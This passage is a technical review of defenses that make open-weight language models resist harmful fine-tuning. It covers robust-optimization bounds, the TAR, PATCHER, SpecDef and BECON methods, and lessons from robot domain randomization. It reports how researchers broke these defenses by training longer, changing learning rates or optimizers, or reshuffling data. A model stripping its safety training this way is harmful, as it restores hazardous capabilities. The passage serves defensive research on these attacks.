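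If an attack type has zero weight in training, c is infinite and the bound does not limit the loss from that attack, however low the average loss is. If TAR drew its six biosecurity attackers equally often, an average loss of 0.05 would cap the loss from each of them at 0.3. But the bound does not apply to any of the 26 attackers in Tamirisa and colleagues' test, because they all ran for longer than the simulated ones.

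Varying more settings over wider ranges brings more attackers under the bound, but it weakens the bound for each of them because each has a smaller probability in training. Suppose a defender draws five settings independently, and the attacker's choice of each lies in a band with a 10% probability. The attacker's combination then has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Capping the loss on that combination at 0.4 would require an average training loss of at most 0.000004, which is too small to measure with any practical number of simulated attacks.

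The model may do far better than the bound, which allows for all the failures falling on this one combination. If learning to resist some attacks also helps against others, the real losses will be spread more evenly. Experiments would have to show whether this happens, because the calculation doesn't imply it.

### Training for the worst part of the distribution

A defender who knows that rare attacks matter can train for them directly. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the training distribution:

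CVaR_α = min over t of { t + E_P[max(ℓ − t, 0)]/α }.

Duchi and Namkoong (2018) explain in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that CVaR at level α equals the highest expected loss under any distribution whose density ratio to the training distribution is at most 1/α. Minimizing CVaR is therefore a form of DRO. If CVaR at α = 0.05 is at most 0.4, then every attack type with at least 5% of the training weight has an expected loss of at most 0.4.

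Averaging the loss over only the worst attackers can give a useful guarantee when the overall average cannot. If 90 of 100 equally likely attackers never succeed and the other 10 succeed half the time, the average loss is 0.05, so the coverage bound is useless for a type with 5% weight. But the worst five attackers have an average loss of 0.5, so no type with that weight can have a higher average loss.

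Focusing on the worst attacks means that most simulations contribute little to the defender's training. With α = 0.05, only about 38 of TAR's 750 simulated attacks would count toward the worst 5%, and fewer than one of PATCHER's 15. Protecting against rare cases can also reduce average performance. In a simulated classification task, Duchi and Namkoong found that their robust models did worse than ordinary ones on data like the training data, but better once the data had shifted far enough.

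CVaR puts a hard cap on how much more likely any single attack can become. An f-divergence instead limits the total amount of reweighting:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(q(a)/p(a))] ≤ ρ,

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so that the divergence is zero when Q and P are the same. The choice f(t) = t log t − t + 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For someone who always uses an attack type with training weight w, and otherwise draws settings as in training, it equals log(1/w). This is about 3.0 for a weight of 5% and 4.6 for 1%. For a weight of zero it is infinite, so no finite budget ρ admits that attacker.

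*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) uses KL-based DRO to train language models against harmful prompts rather than fine-tuning. Its method, WARDEN, weights each training example in proportion to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the example's loss and a smaller τ gives high-loss examples more relative weight. With τ = 0.3, an example with a loss of 0.8 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 0.2. On Mistral-7B, adding WARDEN to an existing training method lowered the average success rate of four kinds of prompt attack from 44.1% to 20.6%. One variant stopped every test attack on Llama-3-8B, but the model's score on harmless requests fell to 65%.

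WARDEN's simulated attacks alter the model's internal representation of a prompt, while most of the tests used attacks written as text, so the improvement carried over to attacks of a different form. This is encouraging, but the KL guarantee does not cover it, because WARDEN only reweights attacks already in the training set.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two reasons adversarial training fails. The simulated attacker may not find the worst attack on a given training example, or the examples may represent real requests poorly. A model can refuse a computer-optimized attack and still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense. Simulated fine-tuning has both problems, because the attacker in the inner loop can be too weak or of the wrong kind. Reweighting the simulated attacks does not add the kinds that are missing.

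One common f-divergence, the total variation distance, does allow for new attacks. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. If a share r of real attacks are of entirely new kinds and the rest follow P, the distance is at most r, and the expected loss is at most E_P[ℓ] + r. With a training loss of 0.02 and 10% new attacks, the bound is 0.12. This bound assumes that every new attack succeeds. It is informative about a population of users who occasionally do something unexpected, but for an adversary who always uses a new method, r is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

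### Known groups of attackers

Group DRO applies when the developer can sort the training attackers into groups, for example by dataset, optimizer or form of update. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define 𝒬 as the set of all mixtures of m known groups:

Q = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_mP_m,

where P_g is the distribution within group g and the q's are nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Expected loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it is highest when all the weight goes to the worst group. The DRO objective then becomes

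minimize max over g of E_{P_g}[ℓ(θ, a)].

This objective no longer depends on how often a group occurs in training. Protection against LoRA attackers would be the same whether they made up 1% or 60% of the simulations, provided there were enough of them to estimate their average loss. In the example with three defenses, treating each attack as its own group leads to choosing defense C.

Group DRO does not help against an attacker from outside the groups, and it still uses the average loss within each group. If LoRA attackers have an average loss of 0.1, one LoRA setup that makes up a tenth of the group could succeed every time. The guarantee is also about a group's true average loss, which can be much higher than the average over the simulated attacks. Sagawa and colleagues found such a gap when they tested classifiers on new examples from the same groups.

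### Distances between attackers

A Wasserstein set can admit attackers with zero training weight. It requires a distance d(a, a′) between any two attackers. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to two piles of sand: the 1-Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. If Q is within distance r of P, then

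E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ] + r · L,

where L, the Lipschitz constant, is the largest change in loss per unit of distance between attackers.

TAR's biosecurity attackers used learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, so a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ had zero weight in the training distribution. Suppose we measure distance in doublings and assume that one doubling changes the loss by at most 0.2. The new rate is about 0.42 doublings from 4 × 10⁻⁵, so its loss can exceed that attacker's by at most 0.08. If we make the same assumption for run length, the loss could rise by up to 0.59 between 64 steps and 500, which is almost three doublings. This kind of guarantee is useful between simulated settings but weakens quickly outside them.

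The same reasoning is needed even when a defender draws settings from a continuous range. Any exact learning rate then has probability zero, so the coverage bound only applies to attackers who spread their choices over part of the range. Any guarantee about an attacker who picks one exact value requires some smoothness assumption.

No one has established a value of L for fine-tuning attacks, and there is reason to think it can be very large. Qi and colleagues broke RepNoise just by reshuffling the attacker's examples, and two orderings of the same data would be close under any natural distance. If attacks that are 0.01 apart can differ in loss by 0.5, then L is at least 50, and the bound is vacuous for any r above 0.02.

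One could instead measure the distance between the weights that two attacks produce. This makes some sense, since the damage depends only on the final weights, and it puts datasets, optimizers and adapters on a common scale. VAA uses a distance of this kind to limit disturbances to the weights. But the defender has to run an attack to find its final weights, and these change whenever the defender updates θ. Distance in weights can also be a poor guide to behavior. Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of a model's weights, which moved them far from their original values without changing any of the model's answers. The same fine-tuning attack progressed at a different speed on the rescaled model.

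Defining the distance between two attackers as the difference in the damage they do would make L equal to 1, but the defender would have to know the damage in advance. Setting the distance between every pair of different attackers to 1 would turn the Wasserstein distance into total variation. A useful distance lies between these extremes. The defender must be able to compute it from the attack's settings, and it must predict damage. Experiments could plausibly provide such a distance for numerical settings such as learning rate and run length. How to measure the distance between two datasets, or between fine-tuning and deleting selected weights, is much less clear. None of the defenses described so far includes such a measure.

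| Uncertainty set | What may change after training | Unseen attackers it admits |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 1/α (CVaR) | How common each attack is, by a factor of up to 1/α | Fresh draws and new proportions of simulated attacks |
| KL divergence at most ρ | How common each attack is, within a total budget | The same |
| Total variation at most r | Anything, for a share r of attacks | Any attacker, but only for that share |
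| Mixtures of known groups | The proportions of the groups | Fresh draws from any known group, however rare |
| Wasserstein distance at most r | The settings of attacks, by an average distance of up to r | Any attacker close enough to the simulated ones |

### What a clean test result proves

All of these bounds use the true average over P, which the defender can only estimate from a limited number of attacks. Suppose a developer finishes training, draws 100 new attackers independently from P, and none of them succeeds. If the true success rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0295, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate under P is below about 3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same calculation to surgeons who have not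 yet seen a particular complication. After n operations without one, the upper limit is 3/n for n above 30.

The attacks used in training cannot serve as this test. Training adjusted θ until those particular attacks did little damage, so their failure is little evidence that a newly drawn attack will fail. Testing many versions of a defense and publishing whichever passes creates a weaker form of the same problem. If attacks have a true success rate of 3% against each of 20 versions, and each version is tested on its own 100 new attacks, the chance that at least one version withstands all 100 is about 62%. The tests must also be independent, so points along a single attack path cannot be counted as separate tests.

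Even a properly run test applies only to attackers who behave like random draws from P. If the test limits the average success rate across P to 3%, the coverage bound still allows an attack type with 5% of the weight to succeed up to 60% of the time. To lower that type's limit to about 10%, the developer would need 600 clean tests drawn from P, or about 30 of that type alone.

A real adversary can choose any attack and keep trying. At a true success rate of 3%, an adversary who draws attackers from P until one works needs 33 attempts on average, which might cost around a thousand dollars in total at the prices Casper and colleagues estimate. The adversary can also use an attack outside P, and the 100 clean tests provide no information about how the defense would perform against it.

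### Guarantees from the training sample itself

The scenario approach, a method for making decisions under uncertainty, derives a guarantee from the sample used in training. The designer draws N scenarios independently and finds the design that minimizes a chosen quantity while meeting a requirement in every scenario. For tamper resistance, a scenario would be an attacker, the requirement would be an attack success rate below some limit, and the quantity to minimize would be lost usefulness.

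Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove how well such a design handles new scenarios. Let V be the probability that it fails on the next draw. For a convex problem with d adjustable numbers,

Pr(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. One of their examples looks for the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points in a plane. Three numbers describe the strip, and with 99.999% confidence it contains at least 99% of the distribution from which the points came. With ten adjustable numbers and the same confidence, 581 scenarios are enough for a failure rate of 5%, and 2,942 for 1%.

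The number of simulated attacks must exceed roughly d/ε, where d is the number of weights and ε is the allowed failure rate. For a model with 8 billion weights and an allowed failure rate of 5%, that is about 160 billion attacks. TAR used 750, and when there are fewer attacks than weights, the right-hand side of the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

The problem isn't convex either. If it were, averaging the weights of two models that resist an attack would always give another model that resists it. TAR also never checks that its final weights resist all the attackers it has sampled.

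Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, remove the need for convexity. Their bound depends on the complexity of the solution, which is the smallest number of scenarios that would have led to the same design. In 500 repetitions of one non-convex example with 400 scenarios, the complexity never exceeded nine, and the true failure rate always stayed below the bound.

This version still requires independent scenarios, and it adds a consistency rule. The order of the scenarios must not matter, and a new scenario must change the design if and only if the design did not already handle it. Training a neural network by gradient steps breaks this rule, because the final weights change when the simulated attacks are reordered or when an attack the model already resists is added. Removing any of TAR's 750 attacks would change the weights at least slightly, so the complexity would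 be 750 out of 750, and at that value the bound allows a failure rate of 100%.

A safety margin can sometimes make up for a small sample. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) gives an example where a solution must lie inside a circle, and each scenario reveals one straight line that touches the circle. A solution that satisfies the constraints from five such lines still violates a new one 20% of the time. Requiring it to stay a set distance from all five lines removes that risk. The equivalent for a language model would be to require every simulated attack to succeed far less often than the acceptable limit. But the margin works in the example because every unseen line touches the same circle, so the sampled lines show roughly where the others must be. Relying on a margin against fine-tuning attacks again requires knowing that unseen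 attackers resemble the simulated ones.

### Randomizing the attackers is different from randomizing the defense

The game theory results that favor randomness concern a defender who acts randomly. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that for any deterministic classifier there is a randomized one with a lower worst-case risk. The three defenses show why, if we raise the loss of C from 0.4 to 0.6. C is still the best single defense, but a defender who secretly tosses a coin between A and B for each attack has an expected loss of 0.5 whichever attack the adversary chooses. According to *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), when classifier and attacker can both randomize, the lowest loss the defender can guarantee equals the highest loss the attacker can force, so moving first is no disadvantage.

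This works when the defender tosses the coin after the attacker has committed to an attack, as is possible with a classifier that runs on the defender's own computer. The developer of an open-weight model has to toss the coin before release, and everyone can see the result. The attacker then uses attack 2 if the published weights are A and attack 1 if they are B. The loss is 1 either way, which is worse than the loss with C.

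Security researchers describe such situations as leader–follower, or Stackelberg, games, in which one side commits and the other observes before choosing. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) applies this model to systems that keep changing their configuration, because a patient attacker can learn the defender's strategy by watching. An attacker who knows how often such a system changes still can't tell what its next configuration will be, but this uncertainty doesn't protect published weights because they stay fixed.

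Drawing the training attackers at random influences which weights the defender ends up with, but the result is still a single set that the attacker can see. With C at its original loss of 0.4, a better choice of P would have led average-case training to pick C, since it does so when attack 2 occurs between 40% and 60% of the time. With C at 0.6, no choice of P works. If attack 2 has a share q, then A has an average loss of q and B has 1 − q, and one of these is always 0.5 or less. Average-case training therefore never picks C, although C is the best defense against an attacker who sees the weights before choosing an attack.

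In general,

max over P of min over θ of E_P[ℓ(θ, a)] ≤ min over θ of max over a of ℓ(θ, a),

and here the two sides are 0.5 and 0.6. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (2026) points out that the same kind of inequality can be strict in its own setting, because the best response to one region of attacks may do badly in another, and it solves the game without changing the order of play. How large the gap is for language models is unknown. A network with billions of weights has many more options than A, B and C, and might be able to combine the strengths of A and B. If it can't, a defender needs a worst-case objective as well as a well-chosen distribution of attackers.

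## Mathematical analysis of longer and different fine-tuning runs

An attacker can easily train for longer than any simulated attack, or use a different optimizer. To extend a guarantee to such attacks, a defender has to assume something about how damage grows along the attack path. The mathematics of gradient descent suggests which assumptions are reasonable, at least in simple cases.

### A loss that falls slowly

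Suppose the attacker's loss depends on a single weight z and equals ½λz², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λz, so each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies z by 1 − ηλ. The share of the original loss that remains after T steps is

(1 − ηλ)^(2T).

The attacker wants this share to be small. With ηλ = 0.001, 88% remains after 64 steps, the length of TAR's simulated attacks, but only 14% remains after 1,000 steps. A defender who stopped at 64 steps might conclude that the defense works when the attack is merely slow.

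At ten times the learning rate, 28% remains after 64 steps, about the same as after 640 steps at the original rate. As long as ηλ is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product ηT. Limiting the number of steps therefore doesn't limit the attack unless something also limits the learning rate. In this example the limit is ηλ = 2, above which each step overshoots so far that the loss grows.

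Real attacks on TAR show a similar pattern. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained a TAR-protected model on hazardous biology, which raised its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 29.0% to more than 60%.

| Learning rate | Average steps needed | Steps × learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Not reached after 510 (30.7% accuracy) | 0.00051 |
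| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 126 | 0.00063 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 76 | 0.00061 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66 | 0.00066 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 66 | 0.00198 |

The product is nearly constant at the three middle rates. The slowest attack seems to show strong resistance, but it ended before its product reached that level, so it may have been too short. The highest rate does not fit this pattern, perhaps because the steps were too large to be efficient.

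### Optimizers that rescale gradients

Adam and its variant AdamW divide each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so step length depends much more on the learning rate than on the gradient's size. An idealized version moves z the same distance toward the minimum at every step. If that distance is 0.1% of the starting distance, the remaining loss after T steps is (1 − 0.001T)², which is 88% after 64 steps and zero after 1,000. A 64-step test could not distinguish this optimizer from plain gradient descent, which still has 14% of the loss left after 1,000 steps.

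The difference is greater if a defense works by shrinking gradients. If it reduces λ by a factor of 100, plain gradient descent leaves 98% of the loss after 1,000 steps. The idealized optimizer still reaches zero, because it uses only the sign of the gradient. A proof that a defense slows plain gradient descent therefore may not apply to AdamW, the optimizer that both TAR and PATCHER simulate.

### PATCHER's bounds on gradient error

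Two propositions in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* estimate how much error PATCHER introduces by simulating attacks shorter than the real one and by reusing each attack vector. They use the following quantities:

- L₋ is the attacker's loss on harmful answers, and L₊ is the defender's loss on safe answers.
- z_T(θ) is the set of weights after T attack steps from θ. The simulated attack has T_train steps and the real one has T_test.
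- g is the true gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in θ on L₊ after the real attack.
- ĝ is the gradient the defender uses instead, namely the gradient of L₊ at the end of the simulated attack.
- σ = ‖ĝ − g‖/‖g‖ is the relative error, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

If σ is below 1, the defender's update points at least partly in the right direction, so a small enough step lowers the loss. If σ is above 1, the update may point the wrong way.

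The first proposition covers simulated attacks that are no longer than the real one:

σ ≤ η(M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)) + O(η²).

The smoothness constants M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the gradients of L₋ and L₊ can change as the weights move. G limits how large the attacker's gradient can be relative to the defender's during the steps missing from the simulation. O(η²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as η² as the learning rate η approaches zero.

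The term with T_test − T_train grows in proportion to the number of steps missing from the simulated attack, because each one moves the weights further from the point where the defender measured the gradient. The other term remains even when the two attacks are equally long, because it comes from the first-order approximation, which ignores how a change at the start of the path affects the rest of it.

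PATCHER's standard simulated attack has 300 steps, while its developers' standard test attack has 2,000. If ηM₋ and ηM₊G were both 0.0001, the full version of the bound would be 0.45 for a 300-step simulation, compared with 0.48 for a 64-step simulation and 0.22 for a 2,000-step one. If both were 0.001, the bound would exceed 6 even for a 2,000-step simulation and so guarantee nothing. These values are only illustrative, but they show that the guarantee depends heavily on small steps and smooth losses.

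The second proposition assumes that simulated and real attacks both have T steps, and that the defender reuses one attack vector for k updates:

σ ≤ B + η²M₋M₊Tk + O(η³),

where B = (1 − ηM₋)^(−T) − 1 does not depend on k. Reuse adds only a second-order term because two small effects multiply. The k updates move the defender's weights a distance proportional to ηk, and the attack vector changes by at most about ηM₋T per unit of that distance. With T = 300, k = 1,000 and both ηM₋ and ηM₊ at 0.0001, reuse adds 0.003 to a total of about 0.034. If both products are 0.001, the reuse term rises to 0.3, and the full bound, including the higher-order terms, is about 2.4.

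Both propositions assume that the simulated and real attackers use the same data, the same learning rate and plain gradient descent, so only the run length can differ. They do not strictly apply to PATCHER's own attacks, which use AdamW. In PATCHER's experiments, lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a lot, but the gains then diminished, although the bound keeps tightening up to 2,000 steps. One explanation the paper offers is that the real attack used different data and so followed a different path.

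A bound on gradient error limits how wrong the direction of an update can be, but it doesn't bound harm or show how low the loss will eventually get. Even with a perfect gradient at every update, the defender could end up with a model that a 2,000-step attack still breaks. L₊ is also only a stand-in for the attack success rate, which has no useful gradient.

### Slowing the attacker through curvature

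Another line of research, called model immunization, tries to shape the attacker's loss so that harmful fine-tuning is slow. The curvature of the loss differs from one direction to another. The largest and smallest singular values of the Hessian, σ_max and σ_min, measure the sharpest and flattest curvature, and their ratio κ = σ_max/σ_min is the condition number. A learning rate above 2/σ_max makes plain gradient descent unstable in the sharpest direction, so the attacker has to take small steps and makes slow progress in the flattest direction.

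Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, build on a standard result for losses that curve upward in every direction. If w* is the best set of weights, then gradient descent with learning rate 1/σ_max satisfies

‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖².

With κ = 1,000, progress in the flattest direction is exactly that of the example with ηλ = 0.001.

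"Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective" defines an immunized model as one that makes the Hessian's condition number much higher for the harmful task than it would be without the model, does not raise it for the harmless task, and still performs the harmless task well. The paper analyzes a linear model that turns inputs into features, and an attacker who trains only a linear classifier on those features. The Hessian is then θᵀKθ, where θ is the matrix that produces the features and K describes the directions in which the attacker's data vary. Both tasks share θ, so if the harmful and harmless data vary in the same directions, in the same order of importance, no θ can make training slow on one task and fast on the other. This is discouraging for closely related subjects such as dangerous and ordinary biology.

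In an experiment on house prices, Zheng and colleagues raised the condition number of the "harmful" task about 19-fold and cut that of the other task to about 5% of its original value. They also tested two image classifiers, with recognizing car models as the harmful task. The condition number rose about eightfold for a vision transformer, with no loss of accuracy on the original task, but only 2.4-fold for ResNet18, whose accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. To show the effect on speed in the house-price experiment, they had to choose the best step size at every step, since an arbitrary one would have hidden the difference in condition numbers. The attackers in these experiments left the features fixed, so the results provide little evidence about fine-tuning all of a model's weights.

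Rosati and colleagues relate curvature directly to a number of steps. For a convex loss with smoothness constant M, Nesterov's accelerated gradient method gets within ε of the minimum after

√(2M‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/ε) − 1

steps, where θ₀ is the starting point and θ* the minimum. Quadrupling M roughly doubles this number. However, it is a number of steps that is enough for the attacker, and a lucky or well-chosen attack may need fewer. Raising M weakens the attacker's guarantee without proving that the attack will take longer.

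Their own method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor α, then inserts layers that cancel the change so the model's answers stay the same. With α = 10,000, attacks with AdamW became unstable at all five learning rates in the table above before the model could relearn hazardous biology. Smaller factors can help the attacker. On the model without SpecDef, an attack with Muon, an optimizer that rescales whole matrices of updates, reached 29% accuracy after 765 steps. With α = 1,000 and the same learning rate, it reached 53% after 335 steps on average.

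SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. More fundamentally, Rosati and colleagues prove that an informed attacker can undo any of a broad class of defenses that work by slowing convergence, using resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. They conclude that such defenses can prevent accidental damage and hinder attackers with little skill or computing power, but cannot secure a model against well-resourced ones.

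### Plateau regions and BECON

Harmful learning can also be fast when the condition number κ is high. Suppose that 90% of the attacker's loss comes from the steepest direction and 10% from the flattest. With a learning rate of 1/σ_max, a single step removes the 90%, even if κ is a million.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, therefore argue that the attacker's gradients must be small as well. Let Δₜ be the difference between the attacker's loss after t steps and its lowest possible value. For κ > 2 and a learning rate between 1/(κσ_max) and 2/σ_max, they show that

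Δₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³Δₜ − (η − 1/(κσ_max))(1 − 1/κ²)‖∇L₋(θₜ)‖².

The theorem applies this inequality repeatedly to get a lower bound for the whole run. With a condition number of κ = 1,000, the first term would preserve 99.7% of the remaining loss at each step, but a large gradient can cancel that term. A defender therefore needs both a high condition number and a plateau, a region where the harmful loss is nearly flat. The theorem also gives an upper bound that depends on the same two properties.

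Unlike the earlier result, this lower bound limits how fast the attack can progress. But it assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset and a loss that curves upward everywhere, which a language model's loss does not. It also requires gradients to stay small along the whole attack path, and a plateau around the released weights may not extend that far. If the attacker starts near a ridge and the distance from it grows by 1% with each step, that distance less than doubles in 64 steps but grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000.

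The method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, BECON, makes each training update as follows:

1. Take one small step that lowers the loss on a batch of harmful examples. Measure how much the loss falls, with more weight on the examples whose loss changes most.
2. Split the batch into small groups and compute the average gradient of each. The largest squared gradient length serves as a cheap substitute for σ_max, and the smallest for σ_min.
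3. Change the original weights so that the model keeps giving safe answers, the harmful step achieves less, the largest squared length grows and the smallest shrinks.

A harmful gradient could be small because the model has already learned the harmful task, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that training on safe answers prevents this. Before any attack, a moderation model flagged only 0.67% of BECON's answers to malicious questions as harmful.

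In the first experiments, the developer controls the fine-tuning, but a customer mixes harmful examples into the data. When 20% of 1,000 examples were harmful and the rest were school mathematics problems, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B to 23.9% if the model had received only ordinary safety training. The share was 20.1% with only the condition-number terms, 10.4% with only the plateau term, and 3.7% with both. This supports the case for plateaus, but when the harmless data were movie reviews, the condition-number terms alone reduced the share from 36.3% to 12.5%, and adding the plateau term reduced it only to 11.2%. A direct adaptation of Zheng and colleagues' method did no better than ordinary safety training with either dataset.

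BECON also made unlearning more durable. After fine-tuning on 60 examples of the forgotten biology material, a model with ordinary unlearning answered 63% of hazardous-biology questions correctly, compared with 36% for a model with BECON added.

In the open-weight attacks, LoRA adapters were trained on purely harmful data. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after different numbers of epochs (passes through the data).

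| Defense | 5 epochs | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON almost completely stops the shortest attack, but by 100 epochs it is hardly better than the others. Booster, which has no condition-number terms, does about as well throughout. Most of these figures come from a single run. RepNoise's low value at 20 epochs was a fluke, since its average over three runs was 32.3%, compared with 25.6% for BECON.

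Raising the learning rate has much the same effect as training for longer. The BECON model gave 47.9% harmful answers after five epochs at 10⁻⁴ and 50.2% after 50 epochs at 10⁻⁵. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe BECON as slowing harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. They also report scores of at most 5.9% against attackers who trained all the weights, but those attackers had only 100 harmful examples and trained for at most five epochs, or about 35 steps at 16 examples per step.

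## Evidence from robots trained in randomized simulators

Mathematics gives clear answers about longer and different attacks only in simple cases, but robotics has a much longer experimental record on a similar problem. Since 2017, researchers have trained robots with domain randomization, which varies the simulator in the hope of preparing the robot for a real world that no simulator matches exactly. This often works, and the cases where it fails are just as informative for anyone who simulates attackers.

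### From random textures to a robotic hand

A robot may need millions of attempts to learn a skill by trial and error, which would be slow and dangerous on real hardware. Simulated attempts are faster and safer, but a simulator never reproduces the real machine exactly. This difference, called the reality gap, includes physical effects that simulators omit, such as bending parts, loose gears and wear, and camera images that lack the detail and noise of real ones. A controller trained in a single simulator can overfit to it, meaning that it comes to depend on the simulator's errors.

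Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tried to close the gap between simulation and reality by making simulated scenes more varied rather than more accurate. If the scenes differ enough from one another, a neural network may treat a real scene as one more variation. Their network had to locate simple objects on a table from a single camera image. Every training image had new random textures (plain colors, gradients or checker patterns), random lighting and up to ten objects that the network had to ignore. These images didn't look realistic, but on 480 real webcam images the network's average error was only about 1.5 cm, accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects in a cluttered scene. The error on simulated images was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so some overfitting remained.

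Tobin and colleagues limited the variety. They placed the simulated camera by hand near the real camera's position, then moved it at random within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box, and they kept the table's height fixed. The randomization therefore covered what they had not measured, around a starting point roughly matched to reality.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to physics in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. They varied mass, friction, damping and delays, and their robot then pushed real objects without further training, according to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works. Also in 2018, another group found that randomized physics was not enough for a four-legged robot. They first had to improve the simulation of its motors, and then randomized only what remained uncertain.

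Another early method, EPOpt (2017), changed the objective to a form of conditional value at risk by training the controller on the fraction of simulators in which it currently does worst. It also adjusts the set of simulators as data from the target system arrive. A related method from the same year finds hard conditions more actively by training an adversary to push the robot off balance. He and Xu conclude that training for hard conditions helps when the target is unknown and failure would be serious, but otherwise lowers performance unnecessarily.

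OpenAI used randomized simulation to train a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom, first to turn objects around in its grip and then, in 2019, to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. For the cube, it introduced automatic domain randomization, which widens the ranges of the simulator's randomized parameters as the controller improves. The controller therefore meets harder variations only once it can handle easier ones.

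All these robots worked in a real environment that was absent from training. But the evidence in this field is uneven in quality. He and Xu graded the main claim of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning, including many that did not use randomization. In 145 papers, a comparison isolated the effect of what the researchers transferred, but only 15 also reported how much results varied between runs. He and Xu found no independent replications.

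### How wide to make the ranges

Controllers trained without any variation in the simulator often fail on real machines. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) tested controllers on two real balancing machines. One tilts a plate to bring a ball to the plate's center, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Controllers trained in one simulator with the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed every trial with the cart and all but two with the plate. Controllers trained in randomized simulators, including those trained with EPOpt, succeeded in most cases. In simulation, the EPOpt controllers did somewhat worse under normal conditions in exchange for doing better under difficult ones, such as low friction.

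Very wide ranges can also fail. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained controllers for a pendulum, using a second simulator in place of a real pendulum so they could repeat the test many times. The "real" pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the designer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. The designer could improve this guess by recording runs of the "real" pendulum. In the table, scores closer to zero are better.

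| Simulated pendulums used in training | Recorded runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the initial guess | 0 | −771 |
| Mass and length each drawn from 0.3 to 3.0 | 0 | −749 |
| Only the measured values | 10 | −344 |
| Only the measured values | 50 | −337 |

The wide range included the true pendulum, but training on it was not measurably better than training on the wrong pendulum. Even after measurement, varying both values by up to 50% in either direction lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. Rizvi and Tomar's explanation is that a single controller for the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum, though they allow that the wide range may have needed more training.

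This setting favored measurement because only two values were unknown and the simulator could reproduce the real pendulum exactly. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful when the simulator leaves something out. In their experiment, randomization helped when the initial guess was further from the truth and the designer had no recordings.

Current practice combines the two approaches. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a study of robotic arm and hand control, first drove each joint back and forth and fitted its simulated stiffness and damping to the recorded movements. It then randomized the physics, with larger ranges for the mass and friction of the objects the hand would hold. Real data can also guide the choice of ranges. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019) found that this choice had a large effect on real performance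 and could be optimized. He and Xu describe two automatic methods for doing this: SimOpt adjusts the distribution until simulated movements match real ones, and BayRn tunes it according to the robot's success in real trials.

### Robots outside the training ranges

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, tested what happens when real conditions fall outside the ranges randomized in simulation. Their humanoid robot is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. Ordinary domain randomization varied its masses between 60% and 140% of their normal values, along with friction, motor properties and several other settings.

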